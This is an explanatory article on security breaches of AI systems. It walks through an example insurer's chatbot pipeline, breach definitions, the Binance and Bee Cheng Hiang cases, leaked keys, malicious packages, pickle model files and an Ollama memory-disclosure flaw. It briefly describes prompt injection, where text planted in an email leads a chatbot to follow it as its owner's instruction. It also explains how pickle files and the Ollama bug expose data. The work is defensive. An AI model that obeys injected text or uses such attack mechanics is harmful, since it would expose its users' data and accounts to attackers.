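# Security breaches of AI systems and the data they expose

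## How AI systems are built and what counts as a breach

A security breach of an AI system occurs when someone gets past the protections around the data it learned from, the software that runs it, the record of what people asked it, or the other accounts it can use. These breaches mostly expose familiar material, such as customer records, contracts, passwords and source code. AI matters here because building and running a model means copying that material into new places, and each copy needs its own protection. In published surveys, the share of organisations that have suffered such a breach ranges from 13% to about 90%. Interpreting that range requires knowing what each part of an AI system holds and which incidents each survey counted.

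A model is only one part of an AI system. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, defines an AI system as an information system that has AI models among its components. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, likewise describes a model in service as one piece of software among sensors, storage and other components. The AI pipeline is the chain of code, data, files and services through which people train, store, deploy and use a model. Its attack surface is every point where an outsider could get in or get data out.

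### One chatbot, stage by stage

An insurer might want a chatbot to answer its employees' questions from internal documents, such as claims manuals, HR policies, contracts, and old correspondence with customers. It could download an openly available model, train it a little further on past support tickets so that it picks up the firm's vocabulary (called fine-tuning), and run it on rented servers. Another firm might rent a finished model from a vendor, which would manage the model and its server while the firm holds a key to the service. The other stages would be much the same.

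Engineers start by copying tickets and documents from the systems that normally hold them into a cloud storage folder, where somebody cleans them and perhaps a contractor labels them. The copies often don't keep the original permissions, so the data team, the contractor and whoever administers the cloud account can all open a personnel file that only HR could open in the HR system. A leak at this stage exposes the documents themselves, in bulk and in readable form.

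The next component is the training code, which consists of scripts that clean the tickets, run the fine-tuning and deploy the resulting model. The insurer's developers keep these scripts in a shared repository that they and the automated build system can access. The scripts contain little customer data, but they may well contain credentials (passwords, API keys and tokens that grant access to other services), because a script must authenticate itself to read the storage folder. Someone who copies the repository could also get the credentials for that folder.

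Most of the code that the insurer's scripts run comes from packages, ready-made software libraries that outsiders write and anyone can download. Once a developer installs a package, it runs with that developer's permissions and can read what the developer can read, even though the people who wrote it have no account at the insurer. Smith and Ingram describe how, in late 2022, a counterfeit of a PyTorch component sent out usernames, files from users' home directories and environment variables, which are settings that often contain credentials. PyTorch is a widely used framework for building models.

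Training produces a model file, which is mostly a very large set of numbers. The machine-learning team can access it, as can anyone with an account on the store where the insurer keeps its models. If somebody uploads the file to a model hub (a public site, such as Hugging Face, for sharing models, datasets and small AI applications) and forgets to mark it private, anyone can download it. The insurer would lose what it spent on training and expose any fragments of support tickets the model has memorised. The insurer also got its starting model from a hub, and some file formats can carry code that runs when the file loads, so a malicious file can give an attacker access to the machine that opens it.

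A model server, also called an inference server, is software that loads the model file into memory and responds to requests over a network. Only the chatbot application and a few administrators should be able to contact it. An intruder could read users' questions and attached documents as the server processes them, copy the model, or use the machine to get into the rest of the network.

The model still has no access to the insurer's current documents, so the firm builds a vector store. Software cuts every document into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. An employee's question is converted the same way. The database finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and the application adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. The store therefore usually holds the text as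 well as the numbers, which makes it a second copy of the document library, and a thief who reached it directly would get everything in it. Data can also be exposed without a hacker, because the chatbot's own account can normally read the whole store. Unless the application checks who is asking, a trainee's question about pay may fetch the directors' contracts.

Chat logs are an easily overlooked store of sensitive data. Employees type things into a chatbot that they would never file anywhere, such as a customer's diagnosis or a draft dismissal letter. The log keeps the questions and answers, often with the user's name and the retrieved passages. Support staff, analysts or an outside monitoring firm may all have access to it. Kiribuchi and colleagues also assume, in their general picture of an AI system, that data from daily operation is used for further fine-tuning. In such a system, a secret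 that somebody typed once can end up in the storage folder with the training data and then in the model file. According to DSCI's *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2026), Singapore's draft guidelines would expect companies that deploy generative AI to track and safeguard prompts, outputs, records of tool activity and internal company data.

Last, the insurer connects the chatbot to email, calendars and the claims database so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Each connection is an account with a credential, and the chatbot can reach whatever that account can. Smith and Ingram explain that a system with a database connection can execute database commands, and one with access to a terminal can execute code. An attacker may not need to steal a password to exploit this access. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in the model's input,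 for instance in an incoming email, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its owner. The loss can extend as far as the chatbot's permissions do, and can include money as well as data if one of its accounts can make payments.

### From flaw to breach

If the vector store's software has a bug that lets anyone who reaches the login page skip the password, the store has a vulnerability, which is a flaw that could let someone break the system's security, whether or not anyone has used it. If the software is fine but an administrator who wanted to test it from home opened the store to the whole internet with no password, the result is an exposure, which means that people who should not be able to reach data or a service can reach it, whether or not anyone did. The two terms describe different problems, not different levels of severity. Good software can have a bad setting,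 and buggy software can run safely on a network that no outsider can enter.

A security incident is usually defined as an event that has harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. Kiribuchi and colleagues sort the effects of attacks under the same three headings. A data breach is a narrower category, in which unauthorised people have obtained protected data by copying it or just reading it. If vandals find the insurer's open store and wipe it without reading the contents, the insurer has had a serious incident but not a data breach, because nobody has learned anything about its customers.

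*Voluntary Undertaking by Stepup (Sup) Pte Ltd*, a case notice from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), describes how an exposure became a breach in a case that did not involve AI. Stepup had misconfigured its database tables so that anyone with a public key could view them. This was an exposure as long as nobody looked at the tables. It became a breach when someone took customers' personal data, which they posted on 7 June 2025 in the company's own channel on the chat service Discord.

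An AI system breach is a security breach in which intruders broke into part of the AI pipeline or data left through it. It is defined by where the breach happened, while a data breach is defined by what the intruders got, so an incident can be one without being the other. A criminal who tricks an HR clerk into emailing the payroll has caused a data breach with no AI system involved. One who takes over the model server to mine cryptocurrency has breached an AI system but may not have read any data. Copying the vector store is both kinds of breach. Surveys that ask about "AI breaches" are usually meant to count incidents that are both, though respondents may well include incidents that are only one or the other.

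### "Potentially put at risk"

Some definitions of a data breach are broader. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defines one as an event in which records containing personal, financial, medical or other confidential data "are potentially put at risk". By that definition, the insurer arguably had a breach as soon as its administrator changed the setting. The report's definition of a compromised record is much closer to the narrow sense, since it refers to information that "has been lost or stolen". Because a breach requires only potential risk, IBM's count of breaches may include events in which no data was stolen.

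Another case from Singapore, also without AI, shows how much the choice matters. A ransomware gang broke into the servers of the firm Meinhardt, encrypted data and stole some of it. The sample it posted on the dark web gave the names and job titles of 73 employees. PDPC's *Voluntary Undertaking by Meinhardt (Singapore) Pte Ltd* says the attack put the data of about 3,000 current and former employees at risk, roughly forty times as many. Neither figure is wrong, but the number of people whose data the gang stole is at least 73 and could be close to 3,000.

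The narrow definition also has a drawback, because applying it requires evidence. PDPC's *Undertaking by TJ Assurance Partners PAC* describes an intruder who had access to one mailbox for about an hour, opened a number of emails and sent phishing messages to the firm's contacts. The incident meets the narrow definition because the intruder read emails, but the firm knew this only because it could reconstruct what the intruder did. If the insurer's vector store was left open for a month with no access records, the insurer has had a breach in IBM's sense but cannot tell whether it has had one in the narrow sense. A manager reporting the incident in a survey would have to choose an answer without knowing whether it was correct.

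### Neighbouring events that surveys and databases mix in

Headlines about "AI breaches" often include AI-enabled attacks, in which the attacker used AI, whatever the target. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, covers cryptocurrency thefts of more than $600 million in which groups linked to North Korea used AI for deepfakes, social engineering and automated searches for flaws. These thefts belong in a record of AI-related harm, but they are not evidence that anyone's AI system was insecure. IBM reports the two categories separately. In its study, 13% of organisations reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and 16% of breaches involved attackers who used AI. The two figures are easy to confuse in a news story because they are so similar.

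Shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without their organisation's approval, is harder to classify. Suppose a claims handler at the insurer pastes a customer list into a free chatbot to tidy up the formatting. The handler was entitled to see the list and nobody broke in, but a copy is now in the logs of a company that should not have it. That is at the least an exposure, and a privacy lawyer might call it an unauthorised disclosure. It becomes an AI system breach only if someone gets past the chatbot company's protections and takes the logs. IBM also reports a separate figure for shadow AI, with 20% of the organisations reporting a breach due to security incidents involving it.

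A model's ordinary answers can also expose its training data. In training data extraction, someone questions a model until it reproduces pieces of the text it learned from. In model inversion, someone uses a model's outputs to reconstruct an approximation of its training data. Smith and Ingram cite a 2015 demonstration by Fredrikson and colleagues that recovered recognisable faces from a facial recognition system. Kiribuchi and colleagues list both among six techniques for learning about training data. The person asking uses the same interface as everyone else and bypasses no access control, so there may be no break-in for an investigator to find. Techgoondu's *Singapore sets AI specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* (2026) includes a warning that personal data may be hard to remove or correct once it has gone into a model.

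If real names and addresses come out this way, people have lost their privacy and the narrow test for a data breach is met. It still makes sense to leave such leaks out of the count of AI system breaches, because the count is meant to show how often somebody breaks in, and these leaks reflect what a model memorised. Prompt injection does count as a break-in, because the attacker's planted text overrides the owner's instructions, even when that text is a polite paragraph in an email. Smith and Ingram add that, for an attacker with access to the system, ordinary hacking of its AI parts is often more workable than mathematical attacks on the model. For example, a thief who is already inside the insurer's storage folder can copy the support tickets directly instead of extracting them one at a time through the chatbot.

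### Two hard cases

In April 2026 an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, asked a generative AI tool to write a program that would send a "mass e-mail using a local list" in batches. The request did not mention hiding the recipients from one another. On 25 April the program sent marketing emails to 1,000 customers at a time with every address in the batch visible, exposing more than 95,000 addresses. The faulty code differed from correct code only in the placement of a couple of brackets. *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) reports that the employee had tested the program by checking its activity logs but never looked at the test email, and that the company had no process for a second person to review the work. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission attributed the breach to human error, not a malfunction of the tool, and found no evidence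 of further misuse. It was the first AI-related data breach reported to the commission.

The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, took months, according to the company's reconstruction in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026). In June an engineer on the team that runs its wallets clicked on a search advertisement and downloaded a malicious copy of a developer tool. Binance spotted it, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were. In September they approached a different engineer with a fake job interview and had him download a coding "assignment" onto his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer to get into one of Binance's internal AI tools, and used the tool to reach the machines of two wallet engineers. One of the machines held a token that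 allowed its user to deploy software. On 29 October the attackers used the stolen credentials to run a malicious script, and between 20:05 and 20:09 five wallets sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP. They took other currencies in the same way. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) puts the total at about $6.3 billion, of which Binance had frozen or intercepted around $2.85 billion by 3 November. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

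| Definition | Bee Cheng Hiang | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Security incident | Yes, through error | Yes, through attack |
| Data breach, narrow sense | Yes: strangers received the addresses | Yes, but only if stolen credentials count as protected data |
| Data breach, IBM's wording | Yes | Yes, though it would not fit IBM's sample |
| AI system breach | No | Yes |
| AI-enabled attack | No: there was no attacker | Not established |
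| Leak through shadow AI | No: the tool never handled the addresses | No |

The "No" for Bee Cheng Hiang under AI system breach is the entry most open to dispute, because the regulator, the PDPC, described the case as AI-related. AI did write the faulty code, but the program that leaked the addresses was an ordinary mailing script. The addresses stayed on a local list, and the PDPC said that no AI-powered process had managed, processed or generated them. If the AI pipeline included everything a model writes, the case would qualify, but so would a flaw in any software written with an AI assistant, and the category would gradually absorb most of software security. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) raises the same difficulty. The Canadian company Coinkite had used AI tools to check its bitcoin wallet software, but the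 tools missed a critical flaw, and thieves exploited it. The OECD's monitor lists this as an AI incident, which is reasonable for its purposes, but the thieves broke into a wallet rather than an AI system.

It is hard to say whether the Binance theft was a data breach. The loss that everyone reported was money. In its first notice, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance said it had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked, and it mentioned no customer records. But the attackers did obtain credentials, which are secret data by any sensible reading, so the theft barely meets both the narrow definition and IBM's wording. A privacy regulator that counts only personal data might exclude it. IBM's study would also exclude it, because the sample covers only breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records, and the attackers took only a handful of tokens.

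It is clearer that Binance suffered an AI system breach, because the company itself listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains how the tool gave the attackers control of other people's machines. It may have had a flaw, or it may have had more permissions than it needed. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits either explanation. It is unknown whether the attackers also used their own AI. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe such groups use AI to research and deceive targets, but that belief is about the groups' general habits. A cybersecurity expert in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* says that Binance's AI tools became part of the hack, but this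 doesn't show whether the attackers used their own.

How a case is classified also depends on the date of the evidence. The notice of 30 October traced the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop and did not mention an AI tool. Public accounts first mentioned the tool on 3 November. Anyone classifying the case for a database from the first notice would have no reason to list it under AI.

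## Security research on development code, software packages and model files

The Binance attackers got into the company through software that engineers had downloaded onto their work computers. Security researchers look for similar routes and test them under controlled conditions. Some build a sealed test machine and fill it with dummy passwords. Others use their own accounts on a live service and stop once they have shown that the route works. Holmes describes an example of the second approach in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism*. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, uploaded a language model containing malicious code to Hugging Face. They could then run commands on Hugging Face's servers and read and edit customers' private models stored there. Any user of the site can upload a model, which made the flaw much more serious than one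 that requires a stolen password.

### How credentials leak during development

The insurer's fine-tuning script needs a key to open the storage folder that holds the support tickets. Pasting the key into the script is quickest, but then everyone who can read the script has the key. Keeping it in an environment variable is safer because the code then contains only the variable's name. Even then, running the program can expose the key.

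Data scientists do much of their work in notebooks, files that combine short pieces of code with their output. Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* searched public code repositories for working keys and found more of them in notebooks than in any other type of file. One developer correctly loaded a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service from an environment variable but then printed the configuration, and the notebook saved the printed key. A notebook will also print a variable if someone just types its name, and some debugging functions list all of an object's settings, including keys.

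Wiz, which sells a scanner, suggests that teams clear a notebook's output before sharing it and scan each change for keys before it enters the repository. But most scanners recognise a key by its pattern, so they tend to be slow to detect keys from new AI companies that use different patterns. Wiz listed more than a dozen AI services whose keys at least one popular scanner missed.

Configuration files can also leak access keys. Many developers connect AI tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to outside services. According to Wiz, the setup instructions for several popular MCP tools have users write the key into a configuration file. If a developer puts that file in a public repository, the key becomes public too. Developers can prevent this by having the file refer to an environment variable or by keeping the file out of the repository.

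Container images are harder to check by eye. A container image bundles an application with everything it needs to run the same way on any machine. Developers build one in steps, some of which need a key, for instance to download a private model. Docker, the company behind the most widely used container software, warns in *Build secrets* that keys supplied as build arguments or environment variables persist in the final image. Microsoft (2025) shows how to keep such a key out of the image's build history, which anyone with the image can read. Docker's alternative is a secret mount, which makes the key available for one build instruction and leaves no copy behind. Developers can also do the sensitive steps in a temporary image and copy only the finished files into the one they publish.

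A leaked key can spread, because developers often start from someone else's image. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied small AI applications on the hosting platforms Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. The image of one official Replicate application contained a token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account, and the same token was also in the images of 76 other applications. Leaked keys may also remain in use for a long time. In *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, Dahlmanns and Decker (2023) found about 275,000 servers still proving their identity with private keys that anyone could copy from an image and use to impersonate the servers.

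The same study of hosting platforms shows how a developer can follow the official advice and still leak a key. Hugging Face advises developers to enter their keys on a settings page, and it passes the keys to the application as environment variables. If the application prints a key, the key goes into the log. Hugging Face showed the button for viewing logs only to the developer, but Gu and colleagues found that any user could still fetch the log of any public application. The platform masked its own tokens in these logs but left other companies' keys readable. The researchers' software flagged 936 applications as possible leaks. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed only 94, largely because many of the others printed just the first few characters of a key or printed it only after an error. They recommend that platforms mask every registered key and restrict logs to the owner.

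Printing a key is even riskier when the program belongs to an AI agent. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that combine written instructions for an agent with scripts it can run. They ran the suspicious ones in a sealed environment with fake credentials. Debugging messages were involved in 73.5% of the issues caused by carelessness rather than malice. Most software sends these messages to a screen or a log file, but agent frameworks add them to the model's input, so anyone who can question the agent may be able to extract the key.

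The permissions attached to a key determine what a thief can do with it. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, based on a search for leaks at leading AI companies, describes a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 of one company's private models. Employees of the same company had also leaked keys for Weights & Biases, a service that tracks training runs, and these keys exposed the training data for many private models. Leaked keys belonging to LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, allowed anyone to list the organisation's members. An attacker could use such a list to choose whom to deceive, much as the Binance attackers used what they had learned about an engineer's colleagues.

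The Hugging Face token was in a deleted fork, which is a copy of a repository under another account. Deleting a key from the current version of a file doesn't remove it from the repository's history or from copies other people have made. Chen and colleagues found that keys developers had removed from 107 repositories were still in more than 50 forks. The only reliable response to a leak is therefore to cancel the key and issue a new one. Narrow permissions and an early expiry date limit the damage until the key is cancelled.

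A more thorough defence is to keep the key out of the program entirely. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, point out that a key pasted into an agent's prompt can end up in the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Their employer, Corvic AI, sells a vault that keeps keys away from the agent. The agent names the service it wants, and separate software adds the key to the outgoing request. The product passed all 16 checks the researchers ran. For example, a request to GitHub succeeded, the researchers didn't find the key anywhere they searched on the agent's machine, and the vault didn't send it to any of the unrelated services they tried.

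The vendor ran these checks on its own product, and only one connection worked. A second, to an economic data service, failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. Kenney and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent without the key can still misuse the access it provides.

### What a compromised package can reach

When a developer installs a package, the installer also fetches the packages it depends on, directly or indirectly. A developer who asks for one library may receive dozens, most of them by people the developer has never heard of. Some packages run code during installation, and the rest run when a program first loads them. Either way, the code has the same permissions as the developer.

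People who installed the counterfeit PyTorch component from 2022 had typed every name correctly. PyTorch kept the real component, torchtriton, in its own package index for early test releases. Attackers uploaded a package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python software. As Smith and Ingram explain, the standard installer gave priority to the public copy when a developer had set it to search both indexes. This technique is called dependency confusion. A company can guard against it by specifying which index each private package must come from, and by registering its private names on the public index before anyone else does.

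*CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, describes several other ways to spread malicious code. Anyone can upload to PyPI, which had nearly 640,000 packages, so attackers publish packages whose names differ by a letter or two from popular ones. In March 2024, PyPI temporarily suspended new uploads because of a flood of these lookalikes. An attacker can also make a harmless package malicious through an update, which reaches people who already trust it. PyPI's rules also allow a new owner to take over the name of an abandoned package.

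Inspecting a package before installing it helps only if it already contains the harmful code. *eDySec* (2026) reports that newer attacks can often be detected only during or after installation, for example when the package generates or fetches more code. Researchers therefore install suspect packages on an isolated machine and watch what they do. Attackers may also corrupt a package that people have good reason to trust. Two compromised versions of one such package appeared on PyPI on 24 March 2026.

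A training machine gives such code an unusual amount of access. To fine-tune the insurer's model, the machine must read the support tickets, download the starting model, save copies of the new one and report its progress to a tracking service. It needs a credential for most of these tasks and an open internet connection for some. While the job runs, a single account can reach the tickets, the cloud keys and the new model, which is far more than the server that hosts the insurer's public website would hold.

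Developers' laptops pose a similar problem, because cloud tools save their keys in well-known files in the user's home directory. Chen and colleagues explain that agent skills inherit every permission of the program that runs them, without having to request any particular credential. An ordinary package inherits permissions in the same way, so the theft through torchtriton didn't require a flaw in the victim's computer.

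This risk extends to other organisations through the build system, which turns source code into the packages they install. Smith and Ingram cite work by Khan and Stawinski, who found faulty settings in the automated build process of TensorFlow, another widely used machine-learning framework. These settings would have let an attacker take over build machines, steal a GitHub token and publish malicious releases, which users would have received from the genuine project. Projects can reduce this risk by testing outsiders' contributions on disposable machines that hold no release credentials.

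The insurer's most useful precaution is probably to pin its dependencies. This means its developers record the exact version of each package and a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. Pinning blocks unexpected updates and substituted copies, but it doesn't help if the chosen version was malicious from the start, and such packages can go undetected for years. *CHASE* mentions one that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until it was discovered in November 2024. The insurer can also give the training machine temporary keys that open only the folders it needs, and block connections to addresses it doesn't need to contact.

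### Why loading a model file can run code

A model file is mostly numbers, but some formats are dangerous because of how they store the instructions for putting those numbers back together. Pickle, Python's built-in method for saving an object from memory to a file, can save almost any kind of object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that Pickle does this by writing a small program that rebuilds the object.

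1. When a developer saves a model, pickle writes a sequence of instructions for rebuilding it. If part of the model needs special treatment, the software that defines that part can name a function to run on loading, along with the inputs for it.
2. When someone loads the file, an interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions in order. It keeps unfinished pieces on a stack, where the last item added is the first one available.
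3. Some instructions fetch a function or class by name from the Python software on the user's machine and put it on the stack.
4. Other instructions run the function with inputs from the file, and put the result on the stack.
5. When the instructions end, Python returns the item on top of the stack as the finished model.

In a harmless file, the fourth step might call a function that arranges a list of numbers into a table. But the format doesn't restrict which functions a file can call, so an attacker can write one that runs operating system commands. The commands run as soon as the file loads, before the user uses the model, and with all the permissions of the person or program that opened it. Security specialists have warned about this since at least 2011. Researchers have since found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an outsider remote control of the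 machine.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. According to Hugging Face, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of its header, which is text in a common format called JSON. The header lists each table of numbers with its name, dimensions and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the numbers. A program loads the file by reading the header and copying the numbers into memory. No part of the format can fetch or call a function, which is the step an attacker would exploit.

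Safetensors files are less flexible because they can't rebuild arbitrary Python objects. The code that defines the model's structure has to come from somewhere else, usually a library that the user has already installed, and that library still has to be trustworthy. A badly formed file could also cause trouble without running any code, for instance by exhausting the computer's memory. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a 100 MB limit on the header prevents this.

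Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned an outside security review of the safetensors format. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the reviewers found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, although parts of the specification were imprecise. The full review, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), however, found that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors was vulnerable to code execution. A converter has to open the old file first, so converting an untrusted pickle file carries much the same risk as loading it. Conversion is safest on an isolated machine with no credentials.

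Pickle models are still common on Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues examined repositories there with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 44.9% of those in their March 2025 data contained a pickle model. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise in monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. The 2.1 billion figure overstates the danger, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered a safetensors version, and the count doesn't show which file people loaded. The other 400 million or so were from repositories that offered pickle but not safetensors.

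*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, about four-fifths lower than the earlier figure from Kellas and colleagues. The two figures are not directly comparable, because *DITTO* included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while Kellas and colleagues included popular repositories of any age. *DITTO* also tested many doubtful files, whereas the earlier study relied on file extensions. The most likely explanation is that most publishers of new models now choose other formats, while many older models remain in use. Even among the new repositories, the most popular pickle model had 7.2 million downloads a month.

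### PickleBall and the limits of safer loading

People who need a pickle model can load it with PyTorch's restricted loader, which is now on by default and allows a file to use only a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle models had at least one model that this loader would reject. Some libraries respond by turning the restriction off. For example, anyone who uses the usual command to load a model in flair, a language analysis library, loses the protection without choosing to.

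PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, replaces the single list with separate lists for each type of model. They reasoned that a harmless file needs only the functions that rebuild its own type of model, and that the source code of the model's library shows which functions those are. PickleBall starts from the library's definition of the model and records what Python needs to restore it. It then does the same for every type of object inside the model, until it finds nothing new. This produces a list of items that a file may fetch (1,186 for the flair library) and a much shorter list of those that it may run (62 for flair).

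A modified version of Python's pickle software then enforces both lists while the file loads. Automatic analysis of Python code is imperfect, so a harmless model may refer to an item that PickleBall failed to list. PickleBall replaces that item with an inert placeholder and raises an error only if a program tries to use it. Programs often don't need the missing item because it is left over from training, such as the settings of the software that adjusted the model's numbers.

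The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and on 252 popular models that they assumed were harmless, drawn from 16 libraries. It blocked every malicious file and loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%). PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked all 84 malicious files but loaded only 157 of the harmless models (62.3%). Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 involved two versions of YOLO, a family of image recognition models whose files refer to the same components by inconsistent names. PickleBall loaded 182 of the 189 models from other libraries, so most users would rarely have a harmless model rejected, but YOLO users would have most of theirs rejected.

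The perfect score against malicious files is encouraging, but the sample was not random. Earlier scanning tools had identified 82 of the 84 files on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two, so the set may lack well-hidden attacks. This is less worrying for PickleBall than for a tool that has to recognise malware, because PickleBall blocks whatever a model doesn't need, familiar or not. An attacker might still combine permitted functions to do something harmful. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but didn't rule one out. They also had to edit the code of five of the libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them, which a busy engineer may not want to do.

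Scanners that inspect a model file before anyone loads it are a weaker safeguard, because malicious files have got past them. Formats other than pickle can also carry code. Smith and Ingram describe a similar weakness in Keras, another machine-learning library. Its developers added a safe mode, but for compatibility the library still loaded files from older versions in the less safe way. The insurer should choose the safetensors version of a model when there is one. If there isn't, it should load the file under restrictions, on a machine that has no access to the support tickets. Checking a digital signature is also worthwhile, although a signature only confirms who published the file.

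### From a working route to a rate

A single successful test can prove that an attack route exists. Estimating how often attackers use it would require a count of real attacks on a known group of organisations over a known period, which none of these studies has. Researchers also tend to choose targets where they expect to find a flaw, and they have less reason to publish when they find nothing. Even the large studies are mostly counts of weaknesses, not attacks. Chen and colleagues could exploit 89.6% of the faulty or malicious skills they identified, but they did so in their own test environment with credentials they had planted there. Kenney and colleagues similarly note that finding a key in public code doesn't establish that it still worked or that anyone misused it.

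The package that stole AWS credentials comes closer to evidence of use, because a real attacker planted it and it had 37,100 downloads. But that number includes any downloads by automated systems that copy or scan everything on PyPI. It also doesn't show how many of the downloading machines held AWS keys, or whether the attacker used a key to take data.

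## Security research on model servers, data stores and connected tools

Once the insurer's chatbot is in service, an attacker no longer needs to go through a developer. Researchers have extracted data from model servers, vector stores and assistants connected to other accounts. Often the software was working much as designed, but running somewhere its designers had never expected.

### A server without a login

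Ollama is a free program for downloading models and running them on your own computer. People have downloaded it more than 100 million times from Docker's public library alone, according to *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a report by the data security company Cyera on a flaw in the program. According to Ollama's documentation, the local interface requires no authentication. A user could have a model running on a laptop within minutes, partly because there is no password to set up.

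Running Ollama without a password is reasonable on a laptop. By default, Ollama accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so requests from other machines never reach the program. Anyone who can send it a request is already using the laptop, so a password would add little protection.

But the address is the only protection, and one setting changes it. Ollama's documentation tells people who want to reach the program from other machines to change a variable called OLLAMA_HOST. Its examples set the variable to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on every network connection the computer has. If the engineer moves the model to a shared server and changes the setting so that colleagues can try the chatbot, everyone else who can reach the server can connect too. That may be anyone on the office wifi or, if the server is a rented cloud machine with a public address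 and a permissive firewall, anyone on the internet. Ollama still requires no password, so strangers can chat with the model and, like the owner of a laptop, upload models, create new ones and send them elsewhere.

Cyera, by contrast, states that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default. Wiz's account of an earlier flaw probably explains the disagreement. As of 2024, the standard Linux installation accepted only local connections, while the Docker version listened on all interfaces, so a Docker user could have an open server without changing the setting.

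The usual defence is a proxy, a separate program that checks each user's login before passing requests to the server. Ollama's documentation shows how to set one up with Nginx, a common web server, but the sample configuration only forwards requests, so an administrator who copies it unchanged gets no password protection. Adding a login takes some work, and every tool that uses the model then needs a credential, which can leak like any other key.

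### The length check in CVE-2026-7482

CVE-2026-7482, a vulnerability numbered in the public CVE catalogue, affects all versions of Ollama before 0.17.1. It could give a stranger more from an open server than free use of the model.

The flaw was in how Ollama read uploaded model files. A model file contains tables of numbers and a description of each table, including its size. Users can ask Ollama to convert the numbers to a different precision, usually to make the model smaller. To do this, Ollama loaded a table into memory and converted the numbers one by one, up to the size given in the description. It never checked that the file contained that many numbers.

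An attacker could therefore upload a file that was listed as containing a million numbers but held only a few. After the last real number, Ollama kept reading whatever came next in the computer's memory and copied it into the new model file. On a busy server, that memory also holds text from other people's requests. The attacker could then use Ollama's ordinary model-publishing function to send the new file from the server to a machine they controlled. According to the official record, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), neither creating a model nor publishing one required a login.

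This part of Ollama is written in Go, which, like many programming languages, normally stops a program that tries to read past the end of a table. Go's "unsafe" feature lets developers bypass this check, and Cyera found that Ollama used it in only one place, where the flaw was. The malicious file contained no code, so the precautions that protect people from pickle files would not have helped.

Cyera tried the attack on a test server while three users chatted with a model from their own machines. The returned file contained users' prompts, environment variables and system prompts, which are the standing instructions developers give a model. API keys could also leak, according to GCVE. Some engineers connect coding agents to Ollama, in which case the memory may also hold the source files and results the agents were working with. The attacker can't choose what is in memory at a given moment,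 but could presumably try again later.

GCVE gives the flaw a severity score of 9.1 out of 10, based on how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be, not on how often anyone attempts it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had recorded no known exploitation as of 4 May 2026, the day the record appeared. On 10 May, EPSS, a statistical forecast that GCVE also lists, put the chance that attackers would try to use the flaw within the next 30 days at about 0.1%. Both assessments came very early. Victims might also have trouble noticing an attack, because it consists of requests that Ollama is meant to accept, and a server without logins can't tie a request to a user account.

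The defence is to install version 0.17.1 or later, but an owner has to know that the update matters. Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February and Ollama shared a fix on 25 February. Cyera warned that users would not see the urgency if Ollama released the fix without marking it as a security patch. Cyera then waited almost two months for a CVE number from MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, before getting one from another authorised body. The public CVE record appeared more than nine weeks after the fix. Ollama downloads updates automatically on Mac and Windows, but on Linux, which most shared servers run, the owner has to run the installation script again.

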